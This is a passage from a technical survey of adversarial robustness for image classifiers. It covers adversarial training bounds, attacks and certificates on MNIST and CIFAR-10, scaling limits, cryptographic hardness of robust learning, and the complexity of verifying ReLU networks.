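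*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify data from two Gaussian classes, learning each task from examples in their input. In the limit of unlimited data, the ordinary error of the network with the lowest adversarial loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at least a fixed amount.

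To see why, suppose one feature averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with standard deviation 1. A second, independent feature averages 0.1 and −0.1, with standard deviation 0.05. The second feature is more informative without an adversary, but an adversary with r = 0.1 in the maximum norm can cancel the difference between its averages.

| Linear classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error, r = 0.1 |
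|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary, uses both features | 1.3% | 34.4% |
| Best with an adversary, uses only the first | 15.9% | 18.4% |

In this example, the adversary makes a robust error below 18.4% impossible for linear classifiers, even with perfect training.

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that the best robust classifiers for a finite sample converge to the best ones for the whole distribution as the sample grows, and it bounds the number of examples required. These results apply to exact solutions of the min-max problem, so they do not show that gradient steps on a neural network would find one.

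Ordinary training can also produce a robust network, but perhaps only very slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) analyses gradient descent on a ReLU network with two hidden units. The network's margin almost always approaches the most robust value only at the rate 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the remaining gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. The margin determines how large a perturbation the network withstands, so slow convergence reduces the robustness radius but does not increase the error.

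### Lower and upper bounds on robust error

Since none of these theorems bounds the robust error of a practical image classifier, researchers have to measure it. Attacks give a lower bound, because a successful attack proves that the network fails on that input, but a failed one doesn't prove that the network is robust there. Certificates of robustness, which the semidefinite program in the second section can provide, give an upper bound, because an input without a certificate may still be robust.

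For the classifier sgn(1 − 5x − 100x²) at x = 0, a simple certificate uses the steepest slope within radius r, which is 5 + 200r. The polynomial cannot fall below 1 − r(5 + 200r) within that radius, so the input is robust if this bound is positive. The table compares the bound with the true minimum and with the result of an attack that moves left.

| Radius r | Lowest value the attack finds | True lowest value | Certificate's bound | Robust? |
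|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | yes, with a certificate |
| 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.33 | yes, but without a certificate |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 | no, but the attack misses it |

If an attack succeeds on 27 out of 100 test images and certificates prove that the classifier is robust on another 40, the robust error on all 100 is between 27% and 60%. Better attacks raise the lower bound, and better certificates reduce the upper bound.

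Some methods train the network to minimize a computable upper bound on the robust loss instead of the loss under attack. This makes certificates easier to obtain, but Zou and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the trained network will have useful robust accuracy. The bound may stay too loose to certify many inputs.

### A second attack on MNIST

Awasthi and colleagues tested how much a gradient attack can miss. They adversarially trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. The perturbation radius was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They then ran the attack, PGD, on the test images and separated the images where it succeeded from those where it failed.

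They ran a version of their semidefinite method from the second section on random samples from both groups. They solved the program for only 7% of the radius so that the rounded perturbations would stay within 0.3. The method found adversarial examples for 297 of 300 images on which PGD had succeeded and for 244 of 800 (30.5%) on which PGD had failed.

PGD can therefore greatly underestimate this network's robust error. If PGD succeeded on 20% of the test images, for example, the semidefinite method would find adversarial examples for about 30.5% of the rest, and the robust error would be at least about 44%. Even this is an underestimate, because the researchers usually saved time by trying to change the network's answer only to its second choice.

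When the experiment was repeated at a radius of 0.01, PGD succeeded on only 138 test images. The semidefinite method succeeded on all 138, and on 45 of the 100 images about which the network was least certain among those where PGD had failed. These 45 raise the lower bound on the robust error over the full test set of 10,000 images from 1.38% to 1.83%.

The semidefinite method is too slow for large networks. Even for these small images, a single program took 200 seconds on a desktop computer. The gap on this network also doesn't measure how much current evaluations miss, because most of them use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 tends to be only about one percentage point higher under a 40-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy could still be lower than either.

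### A record on CIFAR-10

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, in the maximum norm at the usual radius of 8/255. The previous record on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, was 71.07%. They trained the network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

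The network misclassifies 6.3% of the unaltered test images. AutoAttack raises the error to 26.3% (2,629 of the 10,000 images), which is still far below a trivial classifier's 90%. The network would meet an allowed error of 30% if AutoAttack missed few adversarial examples, but it certainly fails at 20% and at 1%.

A single result on one data set cannot show whether a method is a weak or a strong learner, because a strong learner may use more data and time as ε shrinks. Measuring how the error falls as the network and training set grow is more informative.

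### Where the error levels off

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula for the loss simplifies to

A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. The loss mixes performance on clean and attacked images. Converted to accuracy under attack, the fitted E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%.

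If the formula holds, adversarial training in this setting behaves like a weak learner. It could reach a robust error of 20% with enough computing, but no amount of computing would bring it down to 5%. Getting close to the ceiling would also be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching the human accuracy they measured, which is also about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations. This is roughly a billion times as many as the record network used.

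The prediction extrapolates to about four billion times the compute of the largest of the runs with 100 million images, which took about 2.5 · 10²⁰ operations by Bartoldson and colleagues' formula for training compute. The formula behind the prediction also predicted the loss well on two data sets that they had not used to fit it, but at a similar scale. It describes only one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and network designs to reduce the compute needed.

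The researchers measured human accuracy with a small study of the 2,629 images on which the record network failed. Three of them and the language model GPT-4 classified the altered images. For the table, the researchers assumed that these four would have classified all the other images correctly. The table also gives the error after removing 727 images that the researchers judged invalid because the alteration left their original class unclear.

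| | Error on all 10,000 images | Error without the invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 26.3% | 20.5% |
| Average of the three people | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 14.7% | not reported |

The human figures are not robust errors, because the attacks targeted the network rather than the people. An attack designed to fool people might succeed more often. The sample also included only three people, all from the research team.

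The human error agrees with the predicted floor of 10%, which suggests that much of the floor comes from the images. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a clear picture of a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The benchmark still counts the original label as correct.

This does not prove that a perfect robust classifier is impossible at this radius. A proof would require two images with different labels that the adversary can make identical, as it can with the points 4 and 7 in the first section. If there is no such pair, a perfect classifier exists, but it has to answer "horse" even when an altered horse looks like another animal. Under the moved-label definition from the first section, with human judgement as the truth, that answer would be a mistake.

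## What the hardness results imply for adversarial training

Adversarial training runs in polynomial time if the network size, data set size and number of steps are all polynomial, so a hardness result for all efficient learners applies to it. In the task that hides a pseudorandom function in an m-bit code, a classifier with the key built in needs only polynomially many logical operations. A network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can carry these out, so some network of polynomial size has robust error zero on this task, even against m/8 bit flips. But if one-way functions exist, adversarial training cannot find a network with robust error noticeably below 1/2, even against a single flip.

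No efficient training method can therefore guarantee a robust error of 40%, or any other constant below 1/2, on every task that some network solves robustly. This holds for every architecture, loss and training attack. But a method may still succeed on a particular task, such as recognizing photographs.

### From constructed tasks to photographs

The conditions of the hardness theorems match the training of an image classifier to different degrees.

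| | Quadratic classifiers, constant error | Pseudorandom function in an m-bit code | Adversarial training on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | quadratic classifiers only | any efficient classifier | a large network |
| Radius required of the output | the full r | as little as one flip | set by convention, such as 8/255 |
| Perfect robust classifier | exists in one of two cases | exists | unknown |
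| Inputs | planted pairs and copies of one point | encoded random words | photographs |

The theorem on quadratic classifiers does not directly apply to neural networks. A network could classify the theorem's data by nearest neighbour, and the proof also fails if the learned classifier only has to be robust at a slightly smaller radius. A smaller radius is often acceptable in practice, since there is no special reason to choose 8/255. The argument against a general guarantee therefore depends on the cryptographic tasks, which remain hard even when the learner may output any efficient classifier and the radius is much smaller.

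The tasks in the hardness results have a perfect robust classifier, while image datasets may include images with no correct robust answer. This does not make learning easier, because hardness in the realizable case carries over to the agnostic case. But it does mean that some measured errors are not evidence of a computational barrier. The record network on CIFAR-10 fails on 26% of the images under attack, and some of those altered images have become clear pictures of another class.

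The cryptographic tasks differ from CIFAR-10 most in their inputs. No efficient learner does much better than a coin toss on the cryptographic tasks, while the record network on CIFAR-10 does far better than guessing. The image task as a whole is therefore not hard in the way the cryptographic tasks are.

On some fixed distributions, the allowed error determines whether efficient robust learning is possible. Suppose 80% of the inputs in a two-class task are easy and the other 20% come from the m-bit code task, and each input shows clearly which kind it is. A perfect robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner does better than guessing on the hard inputs, so every efficient learner has a robust error of at least about 10%. An efficient learner can therefore easily meet a target of 15% but cannot meet one of 5%. Boosting cannot reach 5% either, because it would shift the weight to the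 hard inputs.

### Four explanations for the remaining errors

In their 2018 paper on the Gaussian task, Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: a robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They call these reasons mutually exclusive, which is correct for one data set, radius and error target, but a single network's errors can have several causes.

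A later paper by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues added the case in which robust classifiers exist but every one is too slow to run. Degwekar and colleagues adopt this longer list of cases. They count any large constant accuracy as success and do not consider trade-offs between accuracy and running time, so their scheme does not distinguish a target error rate of 20% from one of 1%.

The best theoretical argument that no robust classifier exists comes from Fawzi and co-authors, whose work Bubeck and colleagues summarize. They assume that a generator produces each image from a random Gaussian code. Suppose a classifier gives one answer for half of the codes and a second answer for the rest. A geometric fact about Gaussians then implies that at least 68% of the codes lie within distance 1 of a code with the other answer, and at least 95% lie within distance 2. A typical code with 100 coordinates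 has length about 10, so these changes are small. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the corresponding images differ by at most L and 2L, respectively.

Bubeck and colleagues object that people classify images robustly with a low but nonzero error rate. For real photographs, L may therefore be so large that the bound permits robust classifiers. The ambiguous CIFAR-10 images are more direct evidence, but they account for only part of the record network's errors.

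Schmidt and co-authors (2018) found a task on which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. A small version shows why. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, each with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 5. The learner doesn't know which class has the positive mean for each coordinate. It multiplies each example by its label (1 or −1), averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to 0.5.

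| Examples averaged | Ordinary error | Robust error, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | above 99.9% |
| 4 | below 0.01% | about 71% |
| 9 | below 0.01% | about 1% |
| 25 | below 0.01% | below 0.001% |

When a classifier is trained on one example, most of each weight is noise. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 coordinates of an ordinary input, but the adversary can exploit every noisy weight at once. If the standard deviation grows in proportion to the fourth root of the dimension d, one example is still enough for ordinary learning, while robust learning needs a number of examples proportional to √d. Schmidt and co-authors prove that no learner can improve on this rate for robust learning.

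Robustness requires only polynomially many extra examples. Bubeck and colleagues show that if a finite list contains a robust classifier for every possible distribution, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length. Schmidt and co-authors' task has about 2^d possible distributions, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

For infinite families, Bubeck and colleagues group similar distributions together. They treat two distributions as similar if one can be turned into the other by moving a small share of the probability any distance and the rest a short distance. The short moves slightly reduce the radius within which the classifier is robust. With this method, relatively few examples are enough for data that resemble the output of a neural network generator.

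Hanneke and Shaeiri's result from the section on boosting also holds in the agnostic case, so robust learning there needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. This does not contradict the result of Schmidt and co-authors, because it compares how many examples each kind of learning needs on its own worst distribution. Even without an adversary, linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions can require on the order of 10,000/ε examples. The task in the table is unusually easy for ordinary learning, so robust learning can need many more examples on that task without exceeding the worst case.

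In practice, training on more images reduces robust error, although the scaling formula from the previous section still predicts an error of about 10% with unlimited images. Synthetic images make it harder to separate the effect of more data from the effect of more computation. If the generator learned only from the original training set, its images contain no new information, so the improvement from adding them shows that earlier methods had not made full use of that set.

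According to Bubeck and colleagues, the Gaussian task requires exponential computation for statistical query algorithms, which include most known learning methods. Even without a robustness requirement, learning functions that a small neural network computes can be hard for these algorithms.

On a purely cryptographic task, a barrier like this keeps robust error near the level of random guessing until the computing time becomes exponential. On CIFAR-10, the loss instead falls smoothly with more training. If a barrier affected only some of the images, it would appear as a floor in the fitted formula, and the formula alone could not distinguish it from the floor that ambiguous images produce. The human study in the previous section points to ambiguity as the cause.

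**Researchers have not yet found the right algorithm.** In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues wrote that the best defence on CIFAR-10 was less than 50% accurate under very small perturbations, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. By 2024, the record accuracy under attack was 73.71%, so the 2018 figure was not a computational limit. But some of the gain came from much larger training runs, and it doesn't show that better algorithms can remove all the remaining errors.

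### When hardness would yield cryptography

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse to their hardness results. Suppose some classifier for a two-class task has robust error at most 10%, but a single efficient attack limits every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy. Then one-way functions exist, and therefore so does secret-key encryption.

The proof applies the attack to random inputs from each class. The robust classifier can still tell the two sets of altered inputs apart, because it labels at least 90% of one set positive and at most 10% of the other. Every efficient algorithm does much worse at telling them apart. A known theorem shows how to build a one-way function from any two distributions that differ greatly but are hard to tell apart efficiently.

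The constants 10% and 60% are flexible. If the robust classifier has error e, the paper's condition implies that one-way functions exist as long as every efficient learner has error above 2e(1 − e). This threshold is 18% for e = 10% and about 2% for e = 1%. If a perfect robust classifier exists, any positive constant lower bound on the error of efficient learners is enough, so a bound of 1% would yield one-way functions just as a bound of 40% would.

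The theorem as printed omits a condition given in the paper's overview, that an efficient process must be able to generate the examples. The random-function task of Degwekar and colleagues satisfies every printed condition and needs no cryptographic assumption. Without the omitted condition, the theorem applied to this task would therefore prove that one-way functions exist, which nobody has done. For photographs, the condition amounts to assuming that a computer could efficiently simulate how the images arise.

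Some tasks would come close to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. To encrypt one bit, the sender would draw a fresh example from the corresponding class and apply the attack. The robust classifier would serve as the secret key. This works only if the sender can generate fresh examples and whoever sets up the system can create a task together with its robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues note that the second condition may be impossible to meet for tasks "supplied by nature".

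They would find it very surprising if image classification produced cryptographic tools. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the surprise would be finding them in image classification. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to learn one, which researchers have not yet discovered.

The definition of hardness limits this reading. The converse, that hardness yields one-way functions, requires a single attack that works against every efficiently learned classifier, such as overwriting a planted label. Attacks on image classifiers are usually tailored to the network, as when PGD follows its gradients. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness against tailored attacks would also yield one-way functions. For any time limit T, they can construct one attack that defeats every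 classifier running within T, but the attack's running time grows with T. Robust image classification could therefore be computationally hard without providing any cryptographic tool.

### Attacking and training ReLU networks

Another kind of hardness concerns the networks themselves, not a distribution of inputs. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network's classification changes within a given radius of a given input.

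Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The input has one coordinate per variable, and every coordinate of the starting point is 1/2. With r = 1/2 in the maximum norm, the adversary can reach every point whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The network treats values above 1/2 as "true" and the others as "false", then outputs the formula's value. It always outputs 0 at the starting point. For the formula "(a or b) and not a", the network outputs 1 at (0, 1), so that point is an adversarial example. If no assignment satisfies the formula, no adversarial example exists.

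Marro and Lombardi then show that finding robust parameters is harder than finding an attack, even for one input, because no attack may work against those parameters. The problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it could get instant answers to other NP problems. The proof turns some of a logical formula's variables into parameters and the rest into inputs. For the formula "θ and y", the parameter θ = 1 allows an attack with y = 1, while θ = 0 allows none.

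They say this difference explains why researchers so often break new defences. But the theorem depends on a validity check, absent from ordinary training, that forces every parameter to be 0 or 1 and to fill a fixed place in the formula. (The printed definition would accept any invalid parameters as a solution, but the proof requires valid ones.) In an ordinary network, the last layer's weights can all be zero, so that every input gets the same answer. This classifier is robust under their definition, which compares the network's answers with each other and sets no minimum accuracy. The theorem therefore does not establish that robust training is hard for networks with free weights.

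Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to practice here. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), training even the simplest neural networks to the best possible fit, with no adversary involved, is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class includes all of NP, yet ordinary training routinely produces accurate networks. Finding attacks is NP-hard in the worst case, but PGD finds many of them in seconds. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that their theorems apply only to the worst case, but they expect the gap to matter in practice because a similar gap exists between the corresponding logic problems.

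In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) points out that when a network's weights are fixed, a question about its inputs involves only linear formulas. If the weights are also unknown, the formulas contain products of unknowns, and the question typically moves from NP and the classes above it to ∃ℝ and its extensions. One example is deciding whether a network that has failed certification can be repaired without losing its other guarantees. Marro and Lombardi's problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ because they assume that inputs have a fixed number of digits and, in the proof, that parameters are 0 or 1.

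Wurm also reports a result by Soltanalian about verifying networks after small random noise is added to every weight. No exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average over this noise unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The hardness of verification therefore doesn't depend on perfectly tuned weights. However, the noise is added to constructed networks, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to verify a network trained on images.

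### Certifying one trained network

Even if no efficient method finds robust networks for every task, a particular trained network may be robust on many inputs, and a program may be able to prove it. Such a program, called a certifier, checks one classifier on one input, whereas learning requires finding a good classifier among a vast number of candidates. A certifier may also answer "don't know", while the hardness proofs for exact verification apply only to programs that must always answer yes or no.

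In the hard task for quadratic classifiers, a cautious certifier could confirm that the classifier z − xᵀAx is robust at every pair and return "don't know" at the test point. This would give correct information about two thirds of the list without solving the NP-hard problem. In practice, designers can also choose networks that are easy to certify.

Marro and Lombardi propose running such a check on each input when the network is in use. Their method, Counter-Attack, searches for an adversarial example within radius r of the input and flags the input if it finds one. Suppose an adversary changes the network's answer by moving x to a point x′ at most r away. Since x is within r of x′ and gets a different answer, an exact search around x′ must succeed, and the method flags x′. The adversary can therefore cause inputs to be flagged, but it can't change the network's answer without the method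 flagging the input.

As with the abstaining classifiers of Blum and colleagues in the section on boosting, the method can be guaranteed to avoid flags only where the network is constant within 2r of the original input. If a flag counts as a mistake, the robust error can still be high. The method does not remove the hardness of learning, because a poorly trained network would produce many flags.

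The exact search is NP-hard in the worst case, but defeating it with a radius larger than r can be harder. The adversary has to find a point that the network classifies differently from the original input, and the classification must stay the same everywhere within r of that point. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, but add that it may be easy in practice if the adversary's radius is much larger than r.

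To test how well fast attacks could replace the exact search, they also compared an exact solver with a pool of seven simple attacks on about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The pool overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the pool did about as well in roughly eight hours on one desktop computer, while the main experiment needed about 45,000 hours of processor time.

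This looks much better than the MNIST experiment of Awasthi and colleagues, in which PGD missed many adversarial examples. The two results are compatible, since Marro and Lombardi took the best of several attacks and used networks with only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. With ordinary training, these networks classified only 48 to 56% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The averages also exclude the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver could not establish the exact distance, and fast attacks may have done worse on those. Even a small average error matters when the true distance is close to r. For example, an attack that measures a true distance of 0.098 as 0.102 would wrongly suggest robustness at r = 0.1.

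### Attackers with limited computing power

Robust error also counts perturbations that no efficient attacker could find, so, depending on the task, a classifier might be safer in practice than its robust error suggests.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, give a case in which limiting the attacker to polynomial time hardly helps. They use the moved-label definition of robust error and assume that the n coordinates of an input are independent. If a classifier has any constant ordinary error, a polynomial-time attacker can make it fail on almost every input by changing on the order of √n coordinates. The attacker only needs to query the classifier, look up true labels and sample fresh inputs. The method adapts an attack on coin-tossing protocols, in which a cheater controls the outcome by changing a few of many tosses.

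For example, suppose the inputs are 10,000 random bits and the classifier is wrong exactly when at least 5,117 of them are ones, which happens for 1% of inputs. The number of ones is usually within about 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who turns 250 zeros into ones makes the classifier wrong on 99.6% of inputs.

Even a much lower ordinary error adds little robustness in this example. If the classifier were wrong only on inputs with at least 5,300 ones, its ordinary error would be about one in a billion, but 433 flips would still be enough to cause an error on 99.6% of inputs. The errors are easy to find in this example, but for classifiers in general, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody guarantee an efficient attack that changes a vanishing share of the coordinates only if the ordinary error shrinks more slowly than log n/√n. Their theorem also doesn't cover images under the usual norm, because neighbouring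 pixels are not independent and the adversary may change every pixel slightly.

On other tasks, limiting the attacker makes a large difference. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start with any classifier that has low ordinary error but is easy to attack by changing a few coordinates. They attach to every input a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The new classifier refuses to answer if the signature doesn't match, and otherwise answers as before.

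An efficient attacker who alters the input cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version, but an attacker with unlimited time can forge one. Because the signature is short, replacing it adds few changes to the input. If the original classifier has an ordinary error of 2% and a robust error of 90%, the new one has an error of about 2% against efficient attackers and still about 90% against unlimited ones.

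In the full construction, each input has its own pair of keys and includes the public key, so the learner needs no extra information. An attacker might then replace the public key with one whose secret key they know. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that a small perturbation cannot turn it into the encoding of another key.

Signatures can also protect the planted label in the m-bit code task. Limiting the attacker's computation doesn't protect an unsigned label, because any attacker can overwrite a single bit. But an efficient attacker cannot change a signed label without invalidating the signature, so a learner can safely use it. This makes it easy to learn a classifier that is robust against efficient attackers, even though no efficient learner can find one that is robust against computationally unlimited attackers on this task.

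This protection relies on the classifier refusing to answer, which Garg and colleagues do not count as a mistake. An attacker can force a refusal by changing a single bit. For cases where the classifier cannot refuse, such as reading traffic signs while driving, they construct another task with two labels. The classifier for this task has almost no error against efficient attackers but an error of about 1/2 against attackers with unlimited computing power.

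Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If an efficient process generates the inputs and a classifier is more robust against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, then some NP problems must be hard on average, not just in the worst case. They leave open whether image classifiers can benefit from such a gap. A signature could protect an image file between a trusted camera and the classifier, but it would not help if someone had put a sticker on a traffic sign before the camera photographed it.
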